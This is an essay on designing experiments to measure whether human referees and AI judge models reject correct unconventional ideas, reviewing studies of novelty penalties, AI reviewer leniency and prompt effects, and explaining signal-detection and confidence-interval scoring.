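A proposal with twelve keywords has 66 keyword pairs, so if 22 of them were new, its novelty would be one third. Boudreau and colleagues ranked the proposals by this share. After they adjusted for topic, the author's record and features of the text, the most novel proposal scored an estimated 2.67 points lower than the least novel. Most of this drop came from the most novel fifth of proposals. Among the less novel ones, a little more novelty raised the score.

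The estimate is weaker than it looks. Reviewers were randomly assigned to proposals, but the experiment could not randomly assign novelty. Without the adjustments, the penalty was only 0.25 points and not distinguishable from zero (standard error 0.20). Boudreau and colleagues argue that the adjustments are sound because they explain nearly as much of the variation as treating every proposal separately would, and because adding more of them did not shrink the penalty. But they had the necessary data for only 689 scores. At about 14 scores per proposal, that is roughly 50 proposals, few enough to fit closely with a long list of keywords and other features. The researchers also accept that highly novel work may really have a lower expected payoff.

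Their finding about expertise is firmer because they did randomise how close evaluators' expertise was to each proposal. Evaluators whose own publications were closest to a proposal's subject scored it about one point lower than those furthest away. The study found no sign that closeness increased the penalty for novelty, so specialists seem to have been stricter with all proposals in their area.

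### Unease about creative ideas

The remaining experiment, in *The Bias Against Creativity* (Mueller, Melwani and Goncalo, 2010), tested for a dislike of new ideas that people might not admit to. It used an implicit association test, which times how quickly people sort words. Sorting faster when "novel" shares a key with "vomit" than when it shares one with "sunshine" counts as a negative association. A positive score here means a bias against creativity compared with practicality.

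In the first experiment, 28 people were told they might win extra money in a lottery, which was meant to make them feel uncertain, and 45 others were not. The uncertain group averaged 0.15 and the others −0.23, where a negative score meant leaning towards creativity. In the second, 140 students wrote an essay arguing either that every problem has only one correct solution or that it has more than one. They then rated an idea for a running shoe that used nanotechnology to cool the foot. Those who had argued for one solution rated its creativity 5.06 out of 7 on average, and the others rated it 5.76. When asked directly, the groups reported much the same attitudes to creativity.

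The students rated how creative the shoe was, not whether it would work or deserved money. Adjusting for the association test results shrank the essay's effect by only about an eighth, so they explain little of the difference between the groups. A commenter on LessWrong's *People are biased against creativity* pointed out that people could doubt the shoe for reasons other than novelty, because such nanotechnology seemed well beyond what anyone could make. The evidence is also limited because the research used only one shoe and two fairly small samples. ArnoldIT's *Does Fear Trigger Me-Too Innovation?* (2022) reports a later study of attitudes to creative workers, in which people again linked creativity with words such as "poison". Jack Goncalo led that study too, so it is not an independent replication, and the result apparently depended on whether the workers designed sneakers or sex toys.

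### What the experiments leave open

The results are easiest to reconcile if people like moderate novelty but mark down ideas that depart far from what they accept, which would include homeopathic sulphur and the most novel fifth of the grant proposals. Hiding the author's name would not remove this penalty, since Boudreau and colleagues' evaluators never saw names. But the ICLR study found neither a penalty nor a reward, as review scores had almost no correlation with how far papers redirected research. The experiments also define novelty differently. An unusual pair of keywords can count as novel without contradicting anybody, whereas a vindicated idea contradicted most experts.

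None of the experimenters knew which ideas were right. The obesity trial never took place, and nobody established which grant proposals would have worked. Suppose a panel considers 100 highly novel proposals, of which 10 are correct, and accepts 15. It could have accepted all 10 correct ones and 5 wrong ones, for a false rejection rate of 0 percent, or 15 wrong ones, for a rate of 100 percent. The penalty for novelty would be the same in both cases. Testers can tell these cases apart by using historical ideas, because they know which ones turned out to be correct.

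Unlike in the obesity experiment, a tester using historical items can't decide at random which ideas were unconventional, so vindicated ideas may differ from conventional ones in other ways, such as being harder to explain. The tester can partly correct for this by varying the stated expert opinion, as with the invented disputes, and showing only half of the judges the sentence "Most experts in the field reject this". If the sentence raises the rejection rate for right ideas from 35 to 50 percent, expert opinion is causing 15 percentage points of false rejection. This works only for judges who don't already know what experts thought, so it suits obscure items best.

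### Judges who are competent but do not know the case

The people best able to assess an idea are usually the ones who know what became of it.

| Judge | Famous case, such as continental drift | Obscure case from a grant archive |
|---|---|---|
| Specialist | Knows the outcome | Can assess it, but may know the fact from later work |
| Scientist in a neighbouring field | Usually knows the outcome | Can probably assess it with a page of background |
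| Non-scientist | Often knows the outcome | Cannot assess it |

Famous cases are therefore of little use for testing people. Geologists already know that continental drift was accepted, and a lawyer who had never heard of it couldn't weigh Jeffreys's argument from earthquake waves. The test works better with obscure cases, judged by specialists in the same field or a neighbouring one.

Specialists may recognise fewer of the ideas than a tester fears. In Peters and Ceci's experiment, 35 of 38 people failed to notice papers that their own journals had published within the previous three years. But specialists, like AI models, may know that a claim is true without knowing its history. Before recruiting participants, the tester should therefore show the claims alone to a few people from the same field and drop any claim that most of these people already know to be right or wrong.

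Judges from neighbouring fields need a short briefing on what was known at the item date. As with the items themselves, someone who does not know the outcome should write it, and the briefing for a right idea should be no longer or more favourable than the one for its wrong partner. The tester can then use the conventional items to check the judges' competence. A judge who cannot tell right conventional ideas from wrong ones in virology is probably guessing about the unconventional ones too. The tester should set the pass mark for this check in advance, so that nobody can drop judges for giving inconvenient answers.

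The tester should randomly assign each item to judges competent to assess it. If specialists received most of the vindicated ideas and judges from neighbouring fields received most of the conventional ones, the specialists' general strictness would look like resistance to unconventional ideas. The tester should also record how close each judge's own work is to each item, as Boudreau and colleagues did.

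### Running the sessions

Both experiments with fake submissions relied on deceiving referees. Robin Fox, who edited the journal that published the obesity study, warned that such tricks could damage the trust between editors and reviewers, and Ernst called this "fair comment". Garrow asked how else anybody could get reliable evidence about peer review. The deception is also easy to discover. One of Garrow's regular reviewers rang him because two colleagues had received what seemed to be the same paper with slight differences.

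The historical test doesn't need most of this deception. The tester can tell judges that they are in a study, that some of the ideas turned out right and others wrong, and that the full purpose will be explained at the end. But people who know they are being studied may be more open-minded than they would be on a real panel. Mueller and colleagues suggest that people feel social pressure to approve of creativity. Including plenty of conventional items makes the purpose harder to guess, but judges will probably still be somewhat more open-minded than usual, so the measured resistance may be too low.

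Sessions should be short, because De Freitas and colleagues warn that evaluators faced with many ideas tend to use mental shortcuts that disfavour novelty. Each judge should see the items in a different random order. Otherwise the same item would always come last, when judges are most tired, and an item that always followed a very weak idea might look better than it should.

For each item, the judge first writes a sentence or two about the strongest reason for and against the claim, then gives a probability, and then says whether the idea is worth pursuing. Questions about how novel the idea seems should come after these answers, because asking them earlier would draw attention to novelty. Mueller and colleagues' essay experiment suggests that demanding the one correct answer may make people less receptive to unconventional ideas, which is a weak reason to ask for probabilities instead.

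Judges' written reasons help to explain why they rejected an idea, but they are not always the real reasons. Peters and Ceci's referees found serious flaws in papers that earlier referees at the same journals had passed. A tester can check for this by leaving the same weakness, such as a comparison based on 25 trees, in a conventional item and an unconventional one. If 60 percent of judges complain about the small sample in the unconventional item and 20 percent do in the conventional one, many of those who complain about the unconventional item are probably using the sample to justify a doubt they already had. People who do not know which ideas succeeded should sort the reasons into types.

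Asking judges directly whether they penalise unconventional ideas would be much less informative. Professors surveyed by Armstrong rated, from −2 to +2, how avoiding any challenge to existing beliefs would affect a paper's chances at a leading journal. The average was −0.2, so on average they thought it made almost no difference. Armstrong believed the research showed otherwise, and wanted referees' guides to give credit for challenging beliefs and for surprising results. Such guides might reduce false rejections, but they would give the same credit to unconventional ideas that are wrong, such as polywater.

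### Asking what the judges recognised

People have to answer the recognition questions after their last verdict. An AI model can answer them in a fresh session, but a person who is asked to name the first idea will spend the rest of the test trying to name the others. At the end, the judge sees each item again and answers the same questions an AI model would. The judge does this before learning any outcomes, to limit hindsight bias.

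Some judges will confidently misidentify an item. A chemist might mistake an item about an obscure but real effect for the discredited polywater claim and dismiss it. That verdict does not show how the chemist weighs evidence, so the tester should exclude it, along with verdicts from judges who recognized the item correctly, and report how many there were of each.

Leaving out recognised items creates a further problem, because the judges who recognise an idea are often the best informed. Suppose 20 biologists judge an item about RNA. The eight who know most about RNA recognise it, and seven of the other twelve reject it, a false rejection rate of 58 percent. If the eight had not known the outcome, perhaps only two of them would have rejected it, and the rate would have been 9 in 20, or 45 percent. The tester can reduce this bias by checking how often the remaining twelve reject correct conventional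 ideas about RNA. If they reject 55 percent of those too, a lack of knowledge explains most of their rejections.

### Repeating some items

People can give the same idea different scores at different times. In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025) had 63 researchers at Duke University rate seven research ideas in each of two surveys, typically about three weeks apart. Six of the ideas in each survey came from an AI system. The seventh was a control, a summary of a published paper close to the researcher's field, which appeared in both surveys without warning. The study collected 7,938 ratings.

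The control's average score for overall quality rose by 0.44 points on a scale from 0 to 10, but the confidence interval ran from −0.12 to 1.01, so the rise could be due to chance. The inconsistency of individual researchers is much clearer. After allowing for any general shift, the correlation between a control's two scores was about 0.59, where 1 would mean identical scores. A person's score for an idea would have to change by about 4.4 points before anyone could be confident that the person's opinion had changed.

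The control also changed the study's main conclusion. Between the surveys, Zhang and colleagues tuned their system to the researchers' first ratings, and its second set of ideas scored 0.29 points higher than the first. But the control, an idea left unchanged between the surveys, gained more, so the increase is not good evidence that the tuning improved the ideas.

A tester checking whether training makes referees less resistant could make the same mistake. Suppose the referees' average probability for vindicated ideas rises from 30 to 38 percent after a workshop. If their estimates for the repeated items also rise by 6 points, with no change in the evidence, the workshop can account for only 2 of the 8 points. Comparisons within one session are safer because a general shift in mood affects all four groups of ideas, so it helps to include some of each group in every session.

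Zhang and colleagues used one control per person to keep the survey to 20 or 30 minutes, and say that more would have been better. For this test, two would be a reasonable minimum, one conventional and one unconventional, since a judge could become more generous to one kind and not the other. Both should have middling probabilities, so that estimates can rise or fall. If each judge does two sessions of seven items, and two items in each session are controls, that leaves ten new items per judge. Getting ten verdicts on each of 160 items would then take 160 judges, or more if the tester sets aside verdicts on items the judges recognised.

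## Running the test on AI models, and what earlier experiments found

AI models are easier to test than people. A model in a fresh session has no memory of the items it has already judged, so a tester can show it the same idea many times under different instructions. Institutions are also starting to use AI judges on a large scale. The AAAI-26 conference ran AI reviewers on all 22,977 submissions to its main track, according to *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026).

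It is not obvious that these judges resist unconventional ideas. Most recent experiments suggest that they approve too much of everything.

### Judges that approve nearly everything

The largest comparison with experts is a June 2026 survey, *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (Bao, Wu and colleagues, 2026). In it, 26 language models proposed hypotheses about puzzles from recent preprints, mostly in biology and medicine. The scientists who wrote the preprints then rated these hypotheses from 1 to 9 for novelty, feasibility and probability of being true, and said how willing they were to pursue them. The survey collected 25,139 usable sets of ratings from 5,259 scientists.

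Three AI judges rated hypotheses on the same scale as the scientists, but the correlation between their ratings and the scientists' never exceeded 0.35. The scientists rated weak ideas harshly, while the judges rated nearly everything in the upper middle of the scale. Encouraging the judges to use extreme scores raised the standard deviation of their ratings by only 0.33 points. The judges also rated the models' hypotheses as more novel than the authors' own, by 7.30 to 6.20 for DeepSeek-R1 and by 6.67 to 4.36 for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

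The scientists knew that an AI had written the hypotheses, so some of their harshness may have been a reaction to the source. Senior scientists were less willing to pursue the hypotheses, regardless of how highly they rated them. Nobody knows which hypotheses are true, so a judge that liked an idea the experts disliked was not necessarily wrong. The scientists were themselves somewhat conservative. They preferred hypotheses that resembled their own work, and a hypothesis's apparent probability influenced their willingness to pursue it much more than its novelty did.

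AI reviewers of finished papers seem lenient too. *When Your Reviewer is an LLM* (2025) looked at ICLR papers that human reviewers had scored 3.5 on average. AI reviewers gave 98 percent of them a higher score, and the average difference was 2.48 points. Because the papers were picked for their low scores, any second set of reviewers would probably have scored them higher on average, but would be unlikely to score nearly all of them higher.

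*SoundnessBench*, from May 2026, shows how a stricter prompt affects this leniency. Ho and colleagues asked 12 models whether the experiments in each of 1,099 machine-learning proposals could properly test the hypothesis. A standard prompt asked for an assessment, and a strict prompt told the models to reject a proposal unless the idea and the design were clearly strong and well justified. The table gives the percentage of proposals the models approved.

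| Model | Unsound, standard prompt | Sound, standard prompt | Unsound, strict prompt | Sound, strict prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 98.0 | 99.4 | 60.7 | 76.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 74.0 | 96.1 | 10.9 | 35.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 71.8 | 97.2 | 27.8 | 66.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 35.4 | 74.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Average of all 12 | 74.0 | 91.8 | 19.9 | 36.2 |

On average, the strict prompt prevented many approvals of unsound proposals, but also about as many approvals of sound ones. The approval rate was 18 percentage points higher for sound proposals than for unsound ones under the standard prompt, and 16 points higher under the strict one. The prompt mostly changed how strict the models were, not how well they could tell the proposals apart. Claude Opus 4.6 was an exception, since its gap grew from 25 to 39 points. GPT-5.4 had the largest gap under the standard prompt but rejected every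 proposal under the strict one.

The labels are imperfect because the conference reviewers had seen each paper's results, while the models saw only the plan. Ho and colleagues therefore had 12 machine-learning researchers judge 327 of the proposals from the plan alone. Under the standard prompt, the models still approved 65 percent of the proposals that these researchers considered unsound. Memory of the papers doesn't seem to explain the leniency, because the models were about as lenient with papers newer than their training data. The models do respond to obvious flaws but have trouble with subtler ones. When Ho and colleagues gave 100 sound proposals experiments that plainly did not fit the hypothesis, GPT-5.4's approval rate fell from 77 to 1 percent.

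These figures suggest that a strict prompt will make a model dismiss many more good ideas. They are not rates of false rejection in the sense used for historical ideas, because a sound experiment can test a false hypothesis. A strict prompt may affect unconventional ideas most, since an idea that contradicts the experts will seldom look "clearly strong", but Ho and colleagues did not report results for such ideas separately.

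### Novelty ratings and later impact

*HindSight*, from March 2026, compared an AI judge's ratings with what researchers later published. A Llama model wrote 200 research ideas about AI, 100 of them with access to papers from before June 2023. A program then looked for close matches among 27,589 papers from the following 30 months. An idea's score was the highest impact among its matches, or 0 if it had none:

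impact = 0.6 × citations (scaled from 0 to 1) + 0.4 if the paper appeared at a leading conference

The ideas written with access to papers had an average impact score of 0.297, compared with 0.119 for the others. The judge, Qwen3-32B, gave the two groups nearly equal average overall ratings, 7.44 and 7.40 out of 10. In the first group, ideas that it rated as more novel tended to have lower impact scores (rank correlation −0.29). The correlation in the second group was −0.14, which could be due to chance.

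The negative correlation is weak evidence against the judge, because this scoring method undervalues truly original ideas. The Llama model was also trained on data up to December 2023, six months into the period it was supposed to anticipate. *HindSight* calls these months a safety margin, but they seem to be the opposite, because the model could have been trained on some of the papers that its ideas later matched.

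The individual cases are more persuasive. The judge seems to have rewarded vague ambition, giving 8 out of 10 to a broad game-theoretic framework for alignment that matched no real paper and 7.33 to a specific proposal for image generation that anticipated a real one.

### A pull toward accepted views

There is also a good argument for expecting AI judges to be conservative. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) points out that a model trained on the scientific literature may reproduce its consensus even when the consensus is wrong. It also notes that an AI has no reputation to protect and no career invested in a theory, so AI judges could instead be more open to unconventional ideas.

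The evidence for such a pull is mostly indirect. In *Can ChatGPT be a good follower of academic paradigms?*, Thelwall, Schroeder and Dhanda (2026) had GPT-4o mini score 1,490 sociology articles from eight pairs of rival schools. One pair was positivism, which holds that science can measure social facts objectively, and postmodernism, which denies that anyone has a neutral standpoint. The model scored each article under neutral instructions, as a follower of the article's school, and as a follower of the rival school. Some versions of the follower instructions also told it to oppose the other school. In 14 of the 16 groups of articles, the average score was lowest when the model was told to follow the rival school and oppose the article's own.

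Many of these articles did not belong to the school they were supposed to represent, so the researchers ran a second study with better-matched articles. Its prompts described the schools' beliefs without naming the schools, and told the model to "attach less value" to the other view. The hostile version gave the lowest average in seven of ten groups.

Thelwall and colleagues say this does not show an existing bias. Under neutral instructions, the two schools in most pairs received similar scores. Sociology may also be a poor field for testing deference to orthodoxy, because it has several competing orthodoxies. But the experiment does show that a prompt can create a bias. A funder could create one by accident if its instructions summarised the field's prevailing views.

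Zhang and Evans (2025), in *Language Model Perplexity Predicts Scientific Surprise and Transformative Impact*, calculated the perplexity of the abstracts of more than two million papers. Perplexity measures how unexpected a text is to a language model, and the models they used had finished training before the papers appeared. In the natural and social sciences, papers with high perplexity were over-represented in both the most and the least prestigious 5 percent of journals. For one of the models, average perplexity was 9.15 for ordinary research articles, 11 to 12 for papers in year-end lists of scientific highlights, and 12.09 for retracted research articles.

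A judge that dismissed every text it found surprising would therefore dismiss breakthroughs along with badly flawed work. But a model can give a text high perplexity and still approve of it, so a tester could calculate each item's perplexity and check whether the judge rejects the high-perplexity items more often. In the arts and humanities, high-perplexity papers were rarer in the top journals and more common in the bottom ones, so a tester who includes philosophy should analyse the philosophy items separately.

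*Thinking Fast, Thinking Wrong* (He, 2026) provides more direct evidence by testing four models on 40 published findings about the effects of policies. Some of the findings contradict what most people would expect. For example, fining parents who collected their children late from daycare made lateness more common. For 26 of the findings, the models had to say whether the policy had increased an outcome, decreased it or made no significant difference. One version of the prompt included a made-up consensus among analysts that the policy had no effect.

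| Prompt | Accuracy on 8 counter-intuitive findings | Accuracy on the other 18 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 70% | 73% |
| Fictitious consensus | 42% | 31% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 84% | 97% |

The right-hand column is calculated from He's overall averages. The invented consensus lowered accuracy on unsurprising findings at least as much as on surprising ones, so the models seem to have deferred to whatever opinion they were given. Reasoning raised accuracy in both columns but widened the gap between them from 3 points to 13. The wider gap looks a little like resistance, but eight findings are very few, and "counter-intuitive" here means surprising to an informed layperson, not contrary to expert opinion. The models also differed a lot. Averaged over all the prompts, GPT-5.2 was right about the counter-intuitive findings 94.5 percent of the time and GPT-4.1 only 43.2 percent.

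### How a judge can be lenient and resistant at once

These results conflict less than they seem to, because a new idea doesn't have to contradict accepted beliefs. A hypothesis that links a little-studied protein to a disease may be entirely new but consistent with the textbooks, whereas the claim that RNA can cut itself without a protein contradicted what biologists believed about enzymes. A judge could be generous to the first kind of idea and hard on the second.

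Existing tests contain few ideas of the second kind. Bao and colleagues found that authors rarely propose that an expected effect is absent, and that every model did so even less often. In 90.6 percent of the cases where an author did propose this, no model did. Yet some of the most important unconventional ideas are denials that something exists, such as the claim that there is no aether.

Suppose a judge rejects right ideas at these invented rates:

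| Right ideas | Rejected |
|---|---|
| Familiar | 10% |
| New, but contrary to nobody's view | 5% |
| Contrary to what most experts believe | 40% |

This judge approves 82 percent of the right ideas when there are equal numbers of each kind, so it looks lenient. It also slightly favours novelty, but its resistance score is 40 − 10 = 30 points. A tester can look for this pattern by adding a few right ideas that were new but uncontroversial at the item date.

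### A judge trained on results

A model that judges ideas badly may lack the right training. Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, gave models pairs of AI methods and asked which would do better on a set of benchmarks. The answers came from published experiments, so the models had to predict results rather than reviewers' opinions. GPT-4.1 was right about 52 percent of the time. It was right on 77 percent of 1,585 new pairs after training on 6,000 earlier pairs and with help from a program that searched older papers.

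The trained system also did better than the majority view of five experts on a harder set of 45 pairs, getting 29 right (64.4 percent) compared with 22 (48.9 percent). With so few pairs, the size of the advantage is uncertain. On unpublished ideas, which cannot have been in its training data, the system was right 63.6 percent of the time.

This is encouraging because training on outcomes might teach a judge to overrule mistaken opinion. But the task belongs to what Carlsmith calls "number-go-up" research, which has thousands of settled comparisons to train on. History has far fewer settled disputes, and conceptual research has fewer still. The successful version also learned only to name the winner. Training GPT-4.1 on its own written reasoning did not improve it, so a judge that predicts well may not be able to explain its choices.

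### Fixing the prompts in advance

Small changes to a prompt can change many of a judge's verdicts. In *Old Ideas, Novel Problems*, Sternlicht, Shahid and colleagues (2026) asked six models which of two research ideas was novel. In one prompt, they told the models that conference reviewers had found only one of the ideas novel, without saying which. When they removed that remark, GPT-5.4's accuracy on pairs that included an AI-written idea fell by 52.6 points, and its verdict changed on 55.8 percent of those pairs. Removing it affected the other models much less.

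A tester who could choose the prompt after seeing the results could therefore produce almost any conclusion. The tester should write the prompts using practice items, publish them, and only then run the real test. Three versions are enough:

- **Neutral:** "Using only the evidence given, state the probability that the claim is correct. Then say whether you accept or reject it."
- **Lenient:** the same, followed by "If you are in doubt, accept it."
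- **Strict:** the same, followed by "If you are in doubt, reject it."

None of these mentions novelty, reviewers or a school of thought, or tells the model to act as an expert. When He told models they were experienced econometricians, their accuracy on the 26 harder questions fell from 72 to 53 percent, often because they switched to answering "no significant change".

The lenient and strict versions show whether a resistance score depends on the judge's general strictness. The figures below are invented.

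| Prompt | Right conventional ideas rejected | Right unconventional ideas rejected | Resistance (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 2% | 12% | 10 |
| Neutral | 10% | 40% | 30 |
| Strict | 70% | 90% | 20 |

The score shrinks when a judge accepts or rejects nearly everything, because such a judge can't treat the groups very differently. If GPT-5.4 rejected every historical idea under a strict prompt, as it did with the machine-learning proposals, its resistance would be zero, and the tester would learn nothing from that result.

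The main runs should exclude search tools, both because of contamination and because reading earlier papers can bias a judge against new ideas. Sternlicht and colleagues describe a judge that correctly called a combination of two concepts novel. After reading earlier papers on the two concepts, none of which combined them, it reversed its verdict and treated the idea as just a merger of known parts. Wen and colleagues found that giving their model only the abstracts of earlier papers biased it towards older ideas, and that summaries of the full papers reduced this bias. If the judge will have a search tool in real use, the tester can add a separate set of runs with one.

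### Single ratings and paired choices

Leniency matters less when the judge must choose between two ideas. Historical disputes suit this format because the judge can read both sides and say which is better supported. The unconventional side was right in some disputes, such as continental drift, and wrong in others, such as polywater. Suppose a judge picks the right side in 85 percent of disputes where most experts were right and in 55 percent of those where most were wrong. The 30-point gap suggests that the judge favors the majority expert view, if the two sets of disputes are about equally difficult. A judge that always followed the majority would score 100 percent on the first set and 0 percent on the second.

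Paired choices can't replace single ratings, because a judge that must choose one option can't reject both. Wording can also affect these choices. The AI judges in Bao and colleagues' survey agreed with the scientists on 53 to 61 percent of pairs, but their preferences shifted when the researchers rephrased the question without changing its meaning.

Models can also favour whichever idea comes first, so the tester should show each pair in both orders. Wen and colleagues counted a choice as correct only if the model made it both times. Under that rule, a judge that always picks the first idea scores 0 percent, and one that guesses at random scores 25 percent rather than 50. The untrained models scored about 50 percent, so they may have some skill. For example, a model that contradicts itself on 30 pairs out of 100 and is right on 50 of the other 70 scores 50 percent, but it is right 71 percent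 of the time when its choice is consistent. It is better to report right, wrong and inconsistent choices separately.

### Repeated runs and several models

Each item needs several runs under each prompt, since a model may answer the same question differently each time. Sternlicht and colleagues ran each judge three times on each ordering of a pair and took the majority answer. Even so, Claude Opus 4.6 split evenly on up to 35 percent of pairs in some set-ups.

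Repeating a question reduces random variation in a model's answers but does not correct a mistake the model makes consistently. He ran every question ten times, and taking the majority answer raised accuracy on the harder counter-intuitive cases only from 69 to 72 percent. Five runs on each of 160 ideas under three prompts produce 2,400 verdicts per model, but the sample is still only 160 ideas.

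The test needs models from several developers because they behave so differently, as the results for GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 show. But their judgments are not independent. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* reports that two AI reviews of the same paper overlapped by 21.0 percent on average, compared with 3.1 percent for two human reviews. Rejection by four models is therefore weaker evidence against an idea than separate rejections by four people.

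Using a model to help write the items can also distort the results. *LLM-REVal* (2025) reports that AI reviewers scored AI-written papers above matched papers by people. GPT-5.5, for instance, gave the AI papers an average of 5.77 and the human papers 5.44. When people compared the 15 pairs with the largest score gaps, they preferred the human paper in 57 percent of judgements and the AI paper in 33 percent. If a tester uses a model to draft items, that model should draft the items in all four groups, and a different developer's model should judge them.

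### Reading the reasons

The tester should collect and sort a model's explanations in the same way as people's, noting whether each one cites expert opinion or the evidence behind it. In the orchard example, "most botanists blame frost, so this is unlikely" is a bare appeal to consensus, while "some orchards where frost is worst lost all their trees in one season" is an argument. If bare appeals are common when the judge rejects correct unconventional ideas, deference to consensus is a likely cause.

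Their absence is much weaker evidence. When Thelwall and colleagues instructed a model to oppose a school of thought, its scores fell, but they found no report in which it justified a low score by saying that the article belonged to the wrong school.

The tester should therefore also vary the stated expert opinion, as with human judges. Unlike a person, a model can judge both versions of the same item in fresh sessions. One version states that most experts reject the claim, and the other that most accept it. Suppose the model accepts 35 percent of the right ideas in the first version and 60 percent in the second, but mentions expert opinion in only 5 percent of its explanations. Expert opinion then has a large effect on the verdicts, and reading the explanations would not reveal it. The tester can use the invented disputes to check whether that effect is larger than it should be.

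## Scoring the answers when there are few items

To see why a judge rejects correct unconventional ideas, the tester also needs to know how often it accepts wrong ones. Signal detection theory uses both acceptance rates to measure the judge's strictness separately from its ability to tell right ideas from wrong ones. With only a few dozen ideas, both measures will still be uncertain.

### Separating strictness from skill

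The theory assumes that every idea strikes the judge as more or less convincing, and that the judge accepts any idea above a certain bar. Right ideas are more convincing on average, but some wrong ones are more convincing than some right ones. If H is the share of right ideas that the judge accepts and F is the share of wrong ideas that it accepts, then

d' = z(H) − z(F)

c = −(z(H) + z(F)) / 2

The function z converts a share into a number of standard deviations from the middle of a bell curve, so z(0.5) = 0, z(0.8) = 0.84 and z(0.25) = −0.67. Sensitivity, d', is the distance between the average right idea and the average wrong one. The criterion, c, is how far the judge's threshold for accepting an idea is from the midpoint between those averages. A positive value means the judge leans towards rejection.

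Here are invented results for a judge who saw 40 ideas in each of the four groups:

| Judge A | Right ideas accepted | Wrong ideas accepted | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional | 32 of 40 | 20 of 40 | 0.84 | −0.42 |
| Unconventional | 22 of 40 | 10 of 40 | 0.80 | 0.27 |

For the unconventional ideas, z(0.55) = 0.13 and z(0.25) = −0.67, so d' = 0.13 + 0.67 = 0.80 and c = −(0.13 − 0.67) / 2 = 0.27. Judge A separates right ideas from wrong ones about equally well in both rows but is less willing to accept unconventional ideas.

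Judge B accepts the same numbers of right ideas, so both judges have a resistance score of 25 points:

| Judge B | Right ideas accepted | Wrong ideas accepted | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional | 32 of 40 | 8 of 40 | 1.68 | 0.00 |
| Unconventional | 22 of 40 | 18 of 40 | 0.25 | 0.00 |

Judge B's bar stays in the same place, but its ability to tell right from wrong nearly disappears. *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) gives a formula that uses d' to predict how often a judge shown one right idea and one wrong idea together will pick the right one. For Judge B, the prediction is 88 percent for conventional ideas and 57 percent for unconventional ones.

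Judge A needs a lower bar for unconventional ideas. With the bar it uses for conventional ones, it would accept about 32 of the 40 right unconventional ideas and 20 of the 40 wrong ones. To accept 32 of the right ones, Judge B would also have to accept about 29 of the wrong ones, which is not much better than approving everything. Judge B needs more knowledge of the subject, or a more capable model has to replace it.

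Stanislaw and Todorov describe a medical example of how to remedy the first fault. Radiologists sometimes classified the same X-ray differently, partly because some were stricter than others. They were later told to review all the images using a lenient standard, then re-examine the positive ones using a strict one. A grant panel with Judge A's fault could do the same, but a second look would not help a panel that can't tell the proposals apart.

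Language models show both faults. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared two small models on deciding whether a request called for a software tool. The models had almost the same accuracy, 65 and 64 percent, but one rarely used the tool even when it should have, and the other used it on most requests. Adding a fixed pattern to a model's internal activity could shift its criterion without significantly changing its sensitivity. Training on correct answers raised sensitivity, but the gain did not carry over to other benchmarks. It may therefore be easier to make an AI judge accept more ideas than to make it better at telling correct ideas from incorrect ones.

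Dong and colleagues point out that c depends on the examples in the set, because the midpoint does. Weaker evidence for the unconventional ideas can therefore make a judge seem to hold them to a higher standard, just as it can distort the resistance score. Some models are also biased toward the word "no". In four of the 16 models that Dong and colleagues checked with reversed questions, this bias explained most of the apparent caution. It should affect conventional and unconventional ideas alike, so the difference between the two values of c is safer to interpret than either value alone.

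### Perfect scores

If a judge accepts all the right ideas in a group, z(1) is infinite and so is d'. Stanislaw and Todorov describe a common correction, which adds 0.5 to the number of ideas accepted and 1 to the total number of ideas, separately for right and wrong ideas. A judge who accepts 12 of 12 right ideas and 3 of 12 wrong ones then gets rates of 12.5 / 13 and 3.5 / 13, and a d' of 2.38. It is best to apply the correction to every group, including those without extreme rates. It lowers Judge A's 0.80 only to 0.78.

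A d' that relies on this correction depends partly on the sample size. In *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), five AI models checked restaurant recommendations against customer reviews. They wrongly rejected 60 percent of the correct recommendations when given a detailed account of how the assistant had chosen the restaurant, and 39 percent without it. With the account, accuracy fell from 80 to 70 percent. Chen and colleagues attribute the whole fall to a stricter criterion, since d' did not drop (it was 2.42 without the account and 2.66 with it).

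That is a reasonable reading, but the models caught practically every bad recommendation in both conditions. With detailed accounts they caught all of them, so the correction determined how far d' rose above 2. At the same rates, a fifth as many judgements would have given a d' of about 2.1. A test of unconventional ideas would have the same problem if its wrong ideas were crude, and would measure strictness well but skill badly.

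### How much could be chance

Judge A accepted 22 of 40 correct unconventional ideas, or 55 percent. Another 40 ideas of the same sort might have given a different figure. The usual way to show this uncertainty is a 95 percent confidence interval, calculated by a method that should produce intervals containing the true rate 95 percent of the time.

The textbook 95 percent confidence interval is the observed share plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals With Fewer Than a Few Hundred Datapoints*, tested this method on simulated results and found that the intervals were too narrow for small sets. Even with 100 questions, they contained the true value only 92.5 percent of the time. If a judge accepts 12 ideas out of 12, the method gives an interval from 100 to 100 percent, which wrongly implies that there is no uncertainty.

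Bowyer and colleagues recommend either a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval. For an observed share p of n items, the Wilson interval is

( p + 1.96²/2n ± 1.96 √( p(1 − p)/n + 1.96²/4n² ) ) / ( 1 + 1.96²/n )

The 95 percent Wilson interval is 40 to 69 percent for a score of 22 out of 40, 25 to 75 percent for 6 out of 12, and 76 to 100 percent for 12 out of 12. For 22 out of 40, a Bayesian interval that initially treats every rate as equally likely is almost identical.

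The difference between two groups' rates is less certain than either rate. Judge A's resistance is 25 points, and combining the Wilson intervals for the two rates gives an interval from about 4 to 43 points. Chance alone is unlikely to explain the gap, but the judge's resistance could be very small or very large.

The approximate intervals for d' and c are also wide:

| Unconventional compared with conventional | Judge A | Judge B |
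|---|---|---|
| Change in c | +0.70 (0.28 to 1.11) | 0.00 (−0.42 to 0.42) |
| Change in d' | −0.04 (−0.86 to 0.78) | −1.43 (−2.27 to −0.60) |

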